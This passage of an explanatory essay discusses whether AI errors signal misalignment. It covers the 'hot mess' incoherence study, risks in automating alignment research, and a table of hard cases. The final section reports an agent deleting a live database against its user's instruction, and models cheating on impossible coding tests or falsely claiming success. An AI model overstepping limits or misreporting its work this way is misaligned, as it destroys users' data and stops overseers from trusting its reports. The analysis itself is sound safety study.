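so its error-incoherence on that question is *q*. The erratic booking system that is right 90% of the time on every question has an error-incoherence of 90%. The system that always fails on group bookings, and is right about everything else, has an error-incoherence of zero. Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error method for coding tests, and a related one based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

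The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were more scattered. Length may still not be the cause, because a question with several answers that seem defensible could produce both long reasoning and scattered answers.

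Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but it can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also warn that a model trained on a badly chosen goal could still pursue it coherently. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the results provide little evidence about that case.

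*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the measure has little to do with danger. By the formula above, if a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every question, its error-incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%, although both its bias and its variance have fallen. A nearly perfect system could have an error-incoherence close to 100%. A model that behaved well during tests in order to misbehave later would add nothing to the measured error.

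One commenter on the post partly defends the study, arguing that a highly capable system with a firm but wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another replies that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, which would count as incoherent however well the system played. The researchers accepted some of the criticism and revised their summary.

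The study shows that, on tasks with known answers, 2025 models' errors were more scattered when their attempts were longer. Extending this result to systems far more capable than people is conjecture. It also isn't clear how reassuring scattered errors would be, since inconsistent people have often seized power. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that led to the study, denies that most work on AI risk assumes consistent AI, and plans for systems that are at first about as inconsistent as people.

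### Undetected errors in safety research

Confident errors could affect safety more directly if AI systems are used for safety research, and some researchers hope to use them to work out how to align more capable systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways, and is especially interested in the difficulty of evaluating the results. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that doing a lot of it would help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check.

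In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how a plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does something catastrophic, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity. They have no known correct answers to check that judgement against, and they may be wrong in systematic ways.

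An AI system trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to people, so its remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers may also miss some mistakes because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

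Sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion if they share blind spots. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. All five would pass it only once in 100,000 times if they failed independently, but perhaps once in 10 if they depended on the same mistaken assumption. AI agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, so they may miss the same errors when they check one another's research.

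In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these, but in AI safety research the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can measure progress in AI capability by results such as revenue and can recover from failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Undetected errors might therefore slow safety research more than they slow the development of more powerful systems.

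Parts of this argument are supported by good evidence. People do miss errors in AI output, and Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written proofs that look convincing but are false. They give no example of a company wrongly clearing a dangerous model because of such errors, so the rest of the argument is a prediction. The argument is still the best reason for someone who cares only about existential risk to care about confident errors. It does not help show that these errors matter in their own right, because it treats them as important only for their effect on existential risk.

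### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social, could build up until they pass a critical threshold and lead to existential catastrophe. This slower route would also be possible alongside the single decisive event that the philosopher Toby Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be.

Confident errors could contribute to this if people lost the skills they need to check machines, or stopped trusting any source of information. The study of tumour detection suggests that one such skill can decline. That is far from the collapse of a society, and without an estimate of where the threshold lies, counting errors can't show that we are approaching it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more attention to gradual, widespread harms, but they think these are unlikely to be existential. This link has less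 evidence than the other claimed links.

### Four hard cases

The table separates whether a failure is a safety problem in itself from whether it is evidence about loss of control, two questions that people often confuse.

| Case | A safety problem in itself? | Evidence about loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| A search summary gives the wrong year for a film | No | No |
| A sepsis tool misses a patient | Yes, if staff relied on it | No |
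| An agent ignores an instruction and deletes a database | Yes, if the loss is serious | Unclear without knowing the cause |
| A model hides a failure that it has detected | Yes, if someone could come to serious harm by relying on its report | Some |

A model that confidently gives the wrong date for a film is unlikely to cause serious harm. But the same tendency to guess could produce a wrong drug dose, so an evaluator might still count wrong film dates as an easy way to study that tendency.

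If a sepsis tool misses a case, the patient may die, and we can explain the failure without a theory of machine motives. Christiano's definition of alignment hardly applies, since a risk score isn't trying to do anything. A hospital can reduce the danger by retuning the tool on its own patients, or by making sure that nurses don't assume a patient is well because there was no alert.

Replit's agent ignored its user's instruction and deleted the live database, perhaps because it lost track of the instruction in a long session, or because its training had rewarded finishing the job more than obeying. Researchers could investigate by repeating the task many times with the instruction reworded or moved. If the agent usually obeys, the deletion looks like a random error. If it disobeys whenever obeying would stop it from finishing the task, it tends consistently to put the task before its user's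 wishes, which would be much more worrying in a more powerful system. In either case, denying the agent access to the live database would prevent the loss.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. A false claim of this kind looks like any other confident error to the person reading the model's report, but it differs from an honest mistake if the model has already found that its solution doesn't work. Such behaviour is evidence that training can produce systems that mislead the people in charge of them. Bowkis and colleagues still don't count isolated cases as scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. The model may claim to have finished only because training rewarded the appearance of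 success. Developers can look for false claims by comparing the model's report with the log of what it did. This may be easier than finding an honest mistake, because the log already records the failure.
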